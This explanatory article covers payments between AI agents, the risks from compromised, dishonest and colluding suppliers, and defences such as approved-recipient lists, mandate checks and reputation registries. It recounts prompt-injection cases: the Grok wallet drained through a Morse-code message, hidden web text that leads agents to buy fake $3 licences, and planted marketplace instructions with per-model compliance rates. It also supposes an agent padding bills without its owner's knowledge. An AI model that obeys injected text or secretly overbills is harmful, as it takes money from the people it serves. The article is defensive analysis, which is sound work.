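# Collusion and compromised suppliers among AI agents that trade with each other

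## How AI agents buy from one another

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model and other software to carry out a task in many steps. Since 2025, some agents have been able to buy things they need, such as freight price data, an hour on a fast processor or a translated document, without a person approving the payment. The seller is often another agent or an automated service. Most observable payments are for a few cents or less, and they are usually irreversible.

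People who give an agent money usually protect it with a list of approved recipients and rules for which suppliers can be on the list. This works as long as approved suppliers keep behaving as they did when they were approved. But an outsider may take over a supplier, an owner may start to cheat, or several suppliers may collude against the buyer, possibly with the help of the buyer's own agent. The difference matters because the threat of a penalty can restrain a supplier that has something to lose, but not an outsider who has seized the supplier and has no stake in its future.

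### One purchase from start to finish

A small consultancy that studies shipping costs might give a research agent $300 a month to spend with three supplier agents, each with a different owner. One sells a feed of port and freight records at a cent a query, another rents out computing time at $2 an hour, and the third translates customs notices at $15 a document. The consultancy is the principal because it owns the money, and the research agent is its buying agent. The consultancy has also recorded a mandate that allows payments only to these three suppliers, in USDC (a digital token designed to be worth one dollar), up to $300 in any month. The suppliers' payment addresses form the approved-recipient list. Ordinary software outside the language model enforces the list, so the model's output cannot add a fourth address.

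*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, divides a purchase into discovery, authorisation, execution and accounting. A single query to the data supplier goes through all four stages.

Discovery means finding someone to pay. The agent can search a catalogue, where each entry gives a service and a payment address. These catalogues are noisy. In June 2026 the main one for x402, the most widely used payment protocol for agents, advertised 25,163 offers on Base, a blockchain that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase built. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced these offers to 811 payment addresses and found that two operations generating listings from a template accounted for 77% of the entries. The consultancy has already vetted three suppliers, so its agent only has to pick one of them.

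At authorisation, the agent proposes a payment and the wallet software compares it with the mandate. If the payee, currency and remaining budget are in order, the agent signs. A facilitator checks the signed payment and submits it to the blockchain for settlement. According to Cloudflare's developer documentation, the facilitator never holds the money. The supplier returns the freight records with a reference to the transaction, which the consultancy's software should file with the query and the answer. The blockchain records who paid whom and how much, but not what the payment was for.

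Nobody inspects a one-cent query, but for a $15 translation that takes an hour and may come back as nonsense, the consultancy can place the money in escrow and let an evaluator, often another agent, decide whether the work merits payment. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes such evaluators on Virtuals, a platform where agents trade, and warns that they give attackers another target to compromise.

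Each of these steps can succeed while the purchase as a whole goes wrong, even if no party is malicious. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models four protocols in Tamarin, a tool that searches for sequences of messages that violate a stated security property, and reports 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes simpler failures from public bug reports. One project saved the finished work even though the payment had failed. Another verified a payment and ran the paid service but never collected the money. In a third report, a server refused a valid payment.

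### x402, MPP and AP2

The name x402 comes from 402 "Payment Required", a standard web status code that long went unused. The research agent requests a freight record, and the server replies with code 402, a price, a currency and a payment address. The agent signs an authorisation for that transfer and repeats the request with the signature attached. The facilitator verifies and submits the authorisation, and the server sends the record. The buyer doesn't need to open an account or handle an invoice. Coinbase contributed the protocol to a new body, the x402 Foundation, which opened on 14 July 2026 with 40 members, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). An x402 payment proves that someone holding the wallet's key signed it, but the buyer's own software has to check whether the principal wanted the purchase.

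The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo published in March 2026, follows the same pattern under other names. The server issues a challenge, the agent returns a credential, and the server confirms with a receipt. MPP differs mainly in the payment methods it supports. Its *Protocol overview* lists stablecoins on Tempo and ordinary cards through Stripe, and besides one-time charges it offers subscriptions and running sessions. A session would suit the computing supplier, since the agent could pay as the job runs and stop paying when the job ends. The overview also says that buyers' software should check the amount, recipient, currency and expiry before paying, and ignore the seller's written description, because a malicious server could describe one amount and request another.

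Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides evidence that the principal agreed to a purchase, which x402 does not. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the principal signs an "open" mandate, a set of limits on what the agent may buy, on a screen that no language model controls. The agent then shops alone. When a merchant sends back a signed checkout, the agent signs a "closed" mandate for that one purchase, and a cryptographic hash ties the mandate to the checkout so that neither side can swap the contents later. The merchant and the payment provider both use deterministic code to confirm that the purchase respects the limits. If a limit is ambiguous, the merchant can return an error that brings the principal back to approve the purchase in person, as AP2's *Flow Examples* explain. Signed receipts from both sides serve as evidence in a dispute. The current version does not cover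 one shopping agent handing its mandate to another, so if the research agent gave its buying to a sub-agent, the consultancy could not rely on AP2's protections for those purchases.

Google has embedded x402 in AP2, according to a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, so a purchase can carry AP2's proof of permission and settle as an x402 transfer. But even a perfect proof of permission covers only the buyer's side and doesn't show whether the freight records are any good.

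### Payments that nobody can take back

Coinbase tells sellers in its documentation that standard x402 payments are "irreversible once settled", with no chargebacks. It presents this as protection from buyers who pay and then reverse the payment, but acknowledges that the buyer bears the burden of choosing whom to pay. MPP has no refund procedure either. In a one-time charge the money moves at once, so the buyer gets a refund only if the seller decides to send the money back, according to MPP's *Refunds*.

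Suppose an outsider takes over the data supplier on Tuesday and the consultancy finds out on Friday. If the agent had paid by card, the consultancy could dispute the charges with its bank. Because the agent paid in USDC, the consultancy can only ask the thief, who now controls the address, to return the money. Finding the fraud lets the consultancy stop the next payment but doesn't recover the earlier ones, which is why much of the protection has to happen before the agent signs a payment.

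Small payments can add up quickly. At a cent a query, the consultancy's budget covers 30,000 queries, which software can make in a weekend. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that such payments fall below nearly every value threshold and above nearly every count threshold used in financial controls, so controls tuned to human spending miss them.

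### Compromised, dishonest and colluding suppliers

Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text and does not reliably tell them apart. A line in a freight record might state that the supplier has moved to a new address and that the outstanding balance should go there. The approved-recipient list would stop that payment, but it would not stop a line that led the agent to order forty hours of unwanted computing time from an approved supplier. Valentin argues in *The Agent Economy* that prompt injection attacks the agent's decision rather than its execution, so a mandate can have a valid signature without reflecting any real intent. AP2's designers accept this, and their specification classes any agent that runs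 on a language model as a potential attacker.

The buyer's agent reads what suppliers send it, so it matters who controls the supplier. Three possibilities are relevant to this subject.

A supplier is compromised when an outsider controls its agent, keys or software. If a thief copies the data supplier's key, every payment to that approved address goes to the thief, and both the supplier's owner and the consultancy are victims. A dishonest supplier is still under its owner's control but cheats for its own gain, for example by billing 70 minutes of computing for every hour it provides. Collusion is when two or more parties coordinate at the expense of a third, against its rules or interests. The data and computing suppliers might agree to raise their prices together, or the translator might share its fee with the evaluator that passes its work. Colluding suppliers may each deliver exactly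 what the agent ordered, so inspecting deliveries one at a time may not reveal the collusion.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately ignore causes of this sort on the buyer's side. They allow the agent in their models to misbehave and check only whether the protocol still holds. That is sensible for designing a protocol, but anyone deciding how large a deposit to demand from a supplier has to consider the cause of misbehavior, because a deposit works only by influencing the person who would lose it.

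The boundaries between the three are not always clear. Suppose the computing supplier's owner tells its agent to raise revenue, and the agent starts padding the bills without the owner's instruction or knowledge. No outsider is involved. This case belongs with the dishonest supplier because the extra money goes to the owner, who can switch the agent off and would lose any forfeited deposit. The deterrent is indirect, though. It gives the owner a reason to watch the agent but may not affect the agent itself, so it will do little until the owner looks at the bills.

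Hidden text in a customer's document could cause a translation supplier's agent to insert a false payment address into every later translation. The supplier would then be compromised, because an outsider would be steering the agent and collecting the proceeds, even if nobody had stolen a key and the owner still ran the servers. Penalising the owner might encourage better precautions but would not affect the outsider.

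A supplier that has been sold is harder to classify. The owner of a data supplier might sell the business, including its keys and reputation, to someone who intends to cheat for a week and vanish. This is a dishonest supplier by definition, because the buyer really does own it. But the buyer has almost nothing to lose beyond any deposit that came with the business, and will respond to penalties much as a thief would. The labels are therefore a guide to how much the person in control has to lose, and when a label doesn't match what that person has at stake, the stake matters more.

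Sellers that appear separate but secretly have the same owner are called Sybil identities. Strictly speaking, two such suppliers aren't colluding, because there is only one party. The consultancy that buys from them still overpays, but any scheme that relies on one conspirator informing on the other is useless against them.

### How much of this trade is real

x402 payments settle on public blockchains, so anyone can count them. Knowing what the count means is harder, because an x402 payment leaves the same mark as any other USDC transfer that one party signs and another submits. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) treats counts based on that mark as an upper bound for this reason.

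Data from August 2026 show how loose the bound is. Transfers of this type on five blockchains came to $2.59 billion that month, but Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) attributes 88% of that money to a single contract that moves USDC between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents. Two repeating loops made up 83% of the payments small enough to look like an agent's. In one, a wallet on Base had paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days. In the other, a few hundred addresses on the Polygon blockchain sent one cent at a time to a few dozen others, 5.7 million times, for a total of about $57,000. Bitquery estimates the remainder at roughly 2.2 million payments a month.

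Jin and colleagues counted only transfers submitted by known facilitators and found 11.6 million on Base in the 30 days to early August, worth $639,049 in total, or an average of 5.5 cents each. They interpret the 84,314 sellers, compared with 16,892 buyers, as a sign of a broad market. That is hard to accept because Bitquery found that fewer than 6% of the addresses that received a payment on Base in July received another in August, and that the median seller earned $2.50 in August.

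The most careful study of artificial volume is Ling and colleagues' analysis of Base over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. The usual signs of faked trading don't help much here, because honest agents also pay tiny identical sums at regular intervals from wallets funded by one company. Ling and colleagues instead checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's cluster of linked wallets. Of 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, 21% were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a loop with no exit. Another 64% stayed inside a linked cluster. In the largest such cluster, one funder had supplied 337 wallets with near-identical amounts. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments into one hub, and 98% of the money went straight back to the funder.

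Ling and colleagues don't call those internal payments fake, because a company that manages wallets for real customers could produce the same pattern. Their estimate of genuine independent trade therefore ranges from $187,861, the amount they could show reached a named service from outside its cluster, to $20.3 million, everything they could not prove fictitious. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that a separate filter from the analytics firm Artemis marked an average of 64% of x402 transactions as gamed between November 2025 and February 2026. Artemis keeps the filter's rules private so that nobody can design transactions to evade them.

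Even genuine trade may not involve an AI, since a simple script can make the same payments. Hodge started with the $52.7 million that had passed through known facilitators on three blockchains since May 2025. He removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Only between 0.6% and 7.5% of that looked like the work of agents. This averages somewhere between $10,000 and $120,000 a month over the period, and Hodge's own monthly estimate for 2026 is $5,000 to $11,000. These figures may well be too low, because both of his tests classify a buyer as an agent only if the prices it pays vary. An agent that only bought one-cent freight queries would therefore count as a script.

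None of this includes payments made off the public blockchains. Card purchases through MPP or AP2 leave no record that researchers can count. The only figure for trade between agents on Virtuals is an unaudited claim of more than $3 million, which Mao and colleagues report with a warning. As of late 2026, the trade that anyone can verify is a small part of a very large payment count.

A supplier's count of past sales is also cheap to inflate. Ling and colleagues estimate that the network fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators paid them. At that rate, a supplier could fake ten thousand sales to show a prospective buyer, and the facilitators would pay the fees of about $26.

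## What an approved-recipient list can and cannot stop

If a supplier can fake ten thousand sales for $26, a buying agent that chooses sellers by their sales record is easy to mislead. An approved-recipient list takes that choice away from the agent. How well this works depends partly on which software enforces the list.

### Where the check sits

If the consultancy put the rule only in the research agent's instructions, a hidden line in a freight record or web page could override it.

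Adding a second model to review each payment is a weak substitute for a list. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) gave a Claude model the user's task and a proposed transaction, and asked it to allow or deny the transaction. In ten cases the payment would have gone to an attacker's address instead of the payee's, and in five of those the false address resembled the real one. The model allowed four of the ten. A fixed list stopped all ten, because a program that compares addresses character by character rejects a false address however closely it resembles the real one.

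Wallet providers therefore offer to enforce the list in a separate service that holds the signing key, so the agent can request payments but never handles the key. The documentation for Base warns that if the agent held the key, any system with access to the agent's prompt history could extract it. Coinbase's *Policy Engine* describes rules that accept or reject each signing request based on its destination, value and network. According to Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)*, the company applies these rules inside an enclave, an isolated part of a processor, so they hold even if someone steals the agent's login credentials. Circle, which issues USDC, also rejects requests that break an address rule, and caps its agent wallets at 100 USDC a month unless the owner sets another limit.

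Including an address list in a wallet's rules doesn't necessarily stop payments to other addresses. One sample policy from Coinbase allows transfers of up to 1 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) to any address and, under a separate rule, up to 2 ETH to a named address. A wallet with this policy will send 1 ETH to anyone, because the list only raises the limit for the address on it.

The check can also run in a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. Chainlink's *AllowPolicy* describes a contract that extracts addresses from a transaction and rejects the transaction if any of them is missing from the list. The list starts empty, so the contract blocks every transaction until the owner adds an address.

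The facilitator verifies every x402 payment, but it is poorly placed to enforce the list because it never receives the buyer's mandate. It compares the payment with the terms that the seller's server sent. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the checks from x402's facilitator code and ran them on 780 payment authorisations that broke a buyer's mandate. The checks accepted 120 when the terms came from the mandate, and 690 when the seller wrote the terms. The paper suggests that buyers send a cryptographic commitment to the mandate with each payment, so that the facilitator has something from the buyer to check against.

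A list can also serve as a promise to pay only the recipients on it, which someone checks afterwards. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) back such a promise with a deposit that compensates the user if the promise is broken, but the check comes too late to stop an irreversible payment.

### What a mandate permits

You and colleagues define a mandate as five items:

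M = (c, a, Y, κ, [t₀, t₁])

Here c is the blockchain, a is the token, Y is the set of payee addresses, κ (kappa) is the most that may leave the wallet in total, and t₀ and t₁ are the start and end of the period. For the consultancy, c is Base, a is USDC, Y contains the three suppliers' addresses, κ is 300 USDC, and the period is one month. Take a sequence of transfers in which transfer i sends amount vᵢ to address toᵢ at time τᵢ. M permits the sequence if every transfer uses blockchain c and token a, and

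toᵢ ∈ Y and t₀ ≤ τᵢ ≤ t₁ for every i, and Σvᵢ ≤ κ.

The definition covers whole sequences because the cap applies to a total. If the agent sent one cent 30,001 times, each payment would be within the cap on its own, but the last would bring the total to $300.01 and break the mandate. Zhang and colleagues warn that wallet rules that check one transaction at a time miss cases where an agent exceeds its limit by repeating or splitting payments.

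The running total also has to include every agent that spends the same principal's money. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes fifty procurement agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, for a company that tolerates $250,000 of exposure in a day. When one event prompts them all to buy, every order passes its own check, but together the orders exceed the company's limit by a factor of 2.4. The paper proposes a shared ledger that charges each purchase against a single balance and denies any order that would exceed it.

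Somebody also has to translate the merchants and dollars that the principal approves into the addresses and token units that the wallet needs. USDC counts in millionths of a dollar, so the consultancy's κ of $300 is written as 300,000,000. Software that assumed 18 decimal places, as many other tokens use, would make a $15 payment a trillion times too large. You et al. found that an exact payment with this error fails for lack of funds. If the error is in a maximum amount or a standing permission, the other side can take the whole balance.

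### Grok, Lobstar Wilde and the $3 licence

Bankr lets people send and trade tokens by posting commands on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 4 May 2026 an attacker took about $150,000 of a token called DRB from Grok's wallet without stealing a key.

BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first gave the wallet a Bankr membership token, which switched on its full transfer powers. The attacker then posted a message containing Morse code. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Grok decoded it into a plain instruction that tagged Bankr's bot, though the article relied on posts about the incident because the original message was gone. The bot treated Grok's public reply as a command and sent 3 billion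 DRB to the attacker.

A list that Bankr enforced in ordinary code would have refused that address, however the command arrived. It's less clear who would have written the list, because Bankr's founder says nobody at xAI administered the wallet. The current settings in Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* include a list of permitted recipients, which is off by default, and a default limit of $500 per transaction, which would also have stopped a transfer this large. Bankr says 80% of the money came back. A group representing the DRB community says the attacker offered to return it only after the community had obtained his personal details, so the payment system had little to do with the recovery.

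The second case involved no attacker. In February 2026 the OpenAI employee Nik Pash gave an agent named Lobstar Wilde an X account and a wallet holding $50,000. Writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, he recounts that strangers created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began sending a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens to people who begged for money online.

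Then the agent's session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit. The new session rebuilt the agent's habits from old messages, but those messages did not include how many tokens it already held. When a stranger asked for about $320 for an uncle's medical treatment, the agent bought roughly $300 of tokens and then checked its balance. It mistook all 52 million tokens there for its new purchase and sent them all. Pash values them at $450,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000, and ForkLog gives about $250,000.

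An approved-recipient list would have stopped this transfer, but it would also have stopped the agent from paying strangers, which its owner enjoyed watching. A spending cap fits the case better. Even a generous cap of $1,000 a day would have allowed the gifts and blocked the mistake, as long as the wallet priced the donated tokens and counted them towards the cap.

The sums are much smaller in a fraud that the security company Zscaler found in 2026. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as documentation for a Python library. Text placed off the visible page, and repeated in data meant for search engines, claimed that buying a $3 developer licence could resolve an error. An agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ETH to the attacker's address, and the site then displayed a fake licence key. SC Media reports that related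 sites asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses.

Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models, using no real money. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models paid. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* claims that the hidden-prompt campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's evidence doesn't establish this. The attacker's address had received only larger payments, which Zscaler thinks may have come from earlier attacks.

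A $3 payment would pass almost any spending cap, so the consultancy has to rely on its list of approved recipients. Its wallet would block the ETH payment because the mandate includes neither that address nor that currency. If the agent also had a card, the card would need an equivalent restriction.

### Signatures that allow more than they show

An approved-recipient list can easily block unknown addresses, but a wallet can still sign something that names an approved supplier in every visible field and gives away control of the money.

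The owner of tokens on Ethereum or a similar blockchain, such as Base, can either transfer an amount to an address or grant an allowance, which lets a named spender move up to a set amount to any address the spender chooses. A permit is a signed message that creates an allowance.

Suppose the translation supplier's server requests a permit from the research agent instead of a transfer. The permit is for exactly 15 USDC on the Base blockchain, has a Friday deadline, and names the supplier's approved address as the spender. These details all match the mandate, but the spender can send the money to any address. The deadline limits only when someone can submit the permit to the blockchain, and the allowance it creates doesn't expire. If the supplier submits the permit but doesn't spend the money, a thief who copies the supplier's key months later can take the $15.

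You and colleagues deal with this by judging a signed object by everything its holder could do with it. They call this the object's authority closure. For a signed object σ (sigma), Auth(σ) is the set of all sequences of transfers out of the principal's wallet that an adversary could cause with σ and no other signature from the principal. The adversary may control the agent, the seller and the facilitator, and may choose when and how often to submit σ. The object respects the mandate only if

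Auth(σ) ⊆ Allowed(M),

where Allowed(M) is the set of sequences that M permits. A single forbidden sequence is enough to fail the object, even if the intended payment is fine. This explains why simulating the payment first is a poor test. A simulation runs one sequence, and a permit changes no balance when it runs.

To see how ordinary checks perform, You and colleagues generated 2,130 signed objects, some faithful to a mandate and others with deliberate faults. They ran 62,979 short attack programs against these objects on a local copy of the relevant contracts. For 1,680 objects, at least one program made a transfer that the mandate forbade. A check that compared the visible fields and the expiry date with the mandate accepted 295 of those 1,680. A wallet guard with an address list accepted 646, partly because it did not compare dates. Of the 1,680 objects, 265 passed both checks.

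Some of those 265 objects are more dangerous than others. Ninety are permits or similar objects that let the holder redirect the money. One permit, for 285.09 USDC, still let an attacker take the full amount 30 days after the mandate had expired. Another 90 become valid too early, 55 exceed the cap by a few millionths of a dollar, and 30 are pairs of authorisations that pay twice for one purchase, as can happen when an agent retries. You and colleagues chose which faults to include and how many examples of each to generate, so the count does not indicate how common such objects would be in real wallet use.

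A signed object can respect a mandate with a finite payee list, cap and expiry only if its signed fields or trusted contract code fix the recipient, limit the total and keep every transfer within the permitted period. This is a theorem, so unlike the other results it doesn't depend on the sample. An ordinary permit to a supplier can't meet these conditions, whatever its amount or deadline, so the wallet has to refuse it. The usual x402 payment in USDC can meet them because its signature fixes the recipient, the amount and the period in which it is valid.

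You et al. repeated the analysis for buyers who trust their payees and consider a supplier free to forward its own money. In this version, money that an approved payee redirects counts as a payment to that payee. This excused only 60 of the 1,680 objects, and ordinary permits still failed because the allowance never expires. The original, stricter definition also seems better for a supplier that an outsider might take over later, since nobody can know at signing who will hold the supplier's key when the money moves.

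Closure, a checker built by You et al., works out the recipients, total and dates an object could allow and compares them with the mandate. It treats any contract it doesn't recognise as having unlimited power. Closure rejected all 1,680 violating objects and accepted the other 450, typically in 12 microseconds or less. The same team wrote the checker, the test objects and most of the attacks, which they partly offset by using a separate tool that composed its own sequences of operations. That tool found no forbidden transfer from any object Closure had accepted. In two trial checkouts with x402's client software, Closure allowed a 25 USDC purchase and refused payments to another payee, and in one of them it also refused a request for 26 USDC.

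### When conditions change after the check

Even a correct check is based on the blockchain's state at one moment, and that state may change before the transaction executes. Ghosh calls this change state drift and tests what an attacker can do with it.

In one scenario, the wallet pays an approved payee in a token whose owner can charge a fee on every transfer. The fee is zero when the guard checks the payment, but the owner raises it to between 30% and 90% before the payment executes. The wallet sends the right amount to the right address, but the payee receives as little as a tenth of it. In other scenarios, a trader moves the market price just before the wallet's trade, or the owner of a contract replaces its code.

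A simple USDC payment leaves little opportunity for these attacks, because the signature fixes the recipient and amount. They become a concern when an agent must exchange one token for another before paying, or when it pays in a token that a stranger controls.

Ghosh's defence, proof-gated signing, first runs the proposed transaction on a private copy of the blockchain and records its effects on the wallet and the payee. A solver, a program that proves or refutes logical statements, then checks whether those effects comply with the owner's policy at every price within half a percent of the current one. In the tests, the policy allowed each transaction to lose up to $25 plus 3% of the value it sent out, and capped total losses at $5,000 per session.

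The guard then attaches minimum outcomes to the transaction, such as the smallest amount the payee must receive. The solver proves that any result meeting those minimums also respects the policy. The wallet's smart contract executes the transaction and checks the minimums in one indivisible step, so the whole payment is cancelled if a sudden fee increase breaks one of them.

Ghosh tried the guard and several alternatives on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful and 120 harmless.

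| Defence tested by Ghosh | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Static approved list | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy check, no minimum outcomes | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full proof-gated signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

The list did better than its overall score suggests. It stopped every attack except 40 of the 50 that involved drift. In the other ten, the attacker replaced the code of a contract that wasn't on the list, and the list would have let those attacks through too if the owner had approved that contract. The list also refused 20 harmless trades, including trades with honest venues that the owner hadn't listed.

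No attacker gained anything in the 50 drift scenarios under the full guard. The guard's nine failures all came from an attack that drained the wallet through 20 to 30 small trades. Each trade lost about 1.8%, which was within the 3% allowance. The session limit kept the loss below $4,800 in all nine cases.

Ghosh also gave the reviewing model the simulation results. These helped it detect a fake trading venue, but it approved the attack that replaces a contract's code five times out of five, up from two out of five without the results. The simulation ran before the code was replaced, so it showed no problem.

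Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, and warns against reading the percentages as an estimate of real-world protection. An independent audit of the first draft found that the guard credited a payee with the amount sent instead of the amount received. Ghosh fixed the flaw and added the rising-fee scenario, which exploits it, to the suite. Proof-gated signing also doesn't cover permits, which an agent can sign without submitting a transaction, so a wallet that used it would still need something like Closure to check signatures.

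### Stale limits and edited lists

A limit protects the principal only if the software uses the current version. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, gives an invented example. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiations, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

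If the wallet had checked the current limit before paying, the money would have stayed in the account, but the supplier would still have believed there was a deal. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that the agent confirm its authority immediately before it commits, and that marketplaces allow a cooling-off period before transactions become final.

A signed transfer can likewise remain usable after the wallet's owner decides to stop paying the recipient. You et al. point out that a signed transfer with no expiry date stays usable until someone submits it or the wallet uses up the transfer's serial number. If the consultancy drops the translator from its list on Monday, a transfer the wallet signed on Sunday and the agent still holds isn't cancelled.

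An attacker can also target the list itself. Under Coinbase's system, software needs an access key with permission to modify policies to change the rules. If the research agent held such a key, an injected instruction could make it add the attacker's address to the list and then pay it, and the wallet would accept both steps. The agent's key should therefore allow only payments.

Other providers delay the change or involve a person. Circle requires a one-time code sent by email before it changes a policy, according to its *How-to* on spending policies. This helps only if the agent can't read that mailbox. Bankr applies a cooldown period to its list of permitted recipients, which could give an owner time to notice an address they didn't add.

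The Grok theft shows that a wallet's permissions can change without anyone editing a list, because the attacker widened them by sending the wallet a gift. Bankr had once blocked commands from Grok's replies, to stop one model from passing injected instructions to another, but it lost the block when it rewrote its agent. It has since added a stronger version.

People can be fooled into adding the wrong payee too. The tests in You et al. include false addresses that share the first and last four characters with a real one. Every check tested rejected these, but a tired employee who pasted one into the list would make it an approved address. The second campaign Zscaler describes targeted a similar weakness, using a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site carried hidden text, meant for models, that described it as the authoritative DeBank site. Two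 of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they had no reference, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the official site. An agent that helps compile the list needs a trusted source for each address, which is part of vetting a supplier.

### When the approved supplier is the problem

An approved supplier can still take the consultancy's money and deliver nothing, even if the consultancy's wallet signs only transfers that name their recipient, its limits are current, and nobody can alter the list unnoticed.

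This follows from the formal definitions, in which M tests whether the recipient is in Y but has no term for who controls that address today or what the supplier sent in return. Proof-gated signing has the same limitation. Ghosh's measure of unexplained loss subtracts payments to approved payees, so $15 to the translator counts as no loss whether the translation is excellent, useless or missing. These designs work as intended, since a payment guard cannot judge a translation.

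Zhang and colleagues observe that a valid authorisation can keep allowing payments after the trust it was based on has broken down. Payments still pass every check when a thief has the data supplier's key, a computing supplier pads its bills, or two suppliers fix their prices. The wallet will keep paying until someone removes the supplier or the month's $300 runs out.

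## How a supplier earns a place on the list

The wallet pays any supplier on the list, so the consultancy's protection depends on whom it puts there. Suppose it wants a fourth supplier, an agent that forecasts delays at ports, and finds one it has never dealt with. The forecaster can offer its own description of its work, a verified identity, a third party's credential, its past sales and reviews, a deposit it would lose by cheating, or a technical proof of which program it runs. Some of this evidence is easy to fake, and some is reliable but doesn't show whether the forecasts are good.

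### What each kind of evidence is worth

A supplier writes its own description, so it can easily make false claims. The description can also contain injected instructions, which the buying agent reads. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) planted instructions in marketplace descriptions and ran 1,440 trials on eight models. GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash and a Mistral model followed the instructions in at least 99% of trials, and GPT-4o did so in 68%. Two Claude models and Gemini Pro never did. Several of these models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to newer ones.

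A signature made with the forecaster's key is harder to fake, but it proves only that the signer has the key. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, point out that a key doesn't establish who operates an agent or what code it runs. "Know your agent" schemes, named after banks' know-your-customer checks, connect a key to a person or company by verifying the owner and issuing a signed credential. Card networks keep directories for a similar purpose. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, a shopping agent signs its web requests and the merchant checks the signature against a key in Visa's directory.

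These directories mainly reassure merchants about buyers. The consultancy could use a similar directory of suppliers to find out who is receiving its money and whom to sue, but a registered company with a verified address can still sell bad forecasts.

A third party's credential can cover more than identity. The issuer signs a claim about the supplier, and the buyer checks the signature with the issuer's public key and confirms that the claim hasn't been revoked. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines a standard way for outside firms to check an agent's wallet, web application and contract code, among other things. The buyer still needs to know what the firm tested and when. An audit of the forecaster's code in March doesn't show that its forecasts are accurate, or that the code was the same in April.

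Technical proof can close the second of those gaps. In the design by Lin and colleagues, the owner publishes a commitment C to the agent's program, a short value that matches only that program. When the agent turns an input x into an output y, it also produces a proof π. Anyone can check from C, x, y and π that the committed program produced y, without seeing the supplier's private data. A supplier that substituted a cheaper program would fail the check. But a bad forecasting method passes if the supplier runs it faithfully. So does a program given an injected instruction, because the instruction changes the input, not the program.

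A deposit deters the forecaster's owner from cheating, but not a thief who has taken control of the forecaster. The remaining evidence is the supplier's past conduct. If the record is genuine, it is the most relevant evidence, though a supplier can build up a good record and then cheat. Most attempts to help agents trust strangers have focused on recording past conduct.

### The ERC-8004 registries

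The best-known attempt is Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for three public registries, each a smart contract. The Identity Registry gives an agent a numbered token that points to a file with the agent's name, description and service addresses. The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients. The Validation Registry is for verdicts from independent checkers, who might rerun a job or verify a cryptographic proof. The first two went live on Ethereum in January 2026, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working deployment of the third by mid-May.

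Descriptions of the *ERC-8004* standard conflict with each other, perhaps because it has changed so much. The first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) had each agent register a web domain and left buyers to check that the domain belonged to the agent. In both that draft and a later one, a client could leave feedback only with the supplier's authorisation. The later draft also limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed contracts have neither rule. Anyone except an agent's owner or operators can rate it, and the score can be almost any number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸.

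The old authorisation rule would have let a dishonest supplier block feedback from critics while authorising its own fake clients. The current rule allows critics to leave feedback, but also any rival who wants to harm the supplier. The Ethereum draft acknowledges that authorisation only partly limits spam, and that the registry can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless. It expects other companies to build rating services on top of the raw feedback.

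In the deployed Identity Registry, an owner who wants to change an agent's payout address needs a signature from the new wallet, which shows that the wallet's holder agreed to receive the money. The owner can also sell the agent's token. A sale clears the payout address, but the feedback stays attached to the agent's number, so anyone who buys a well-reviewed forecaster also gets its reviews.

### The right supplier and the wrong address

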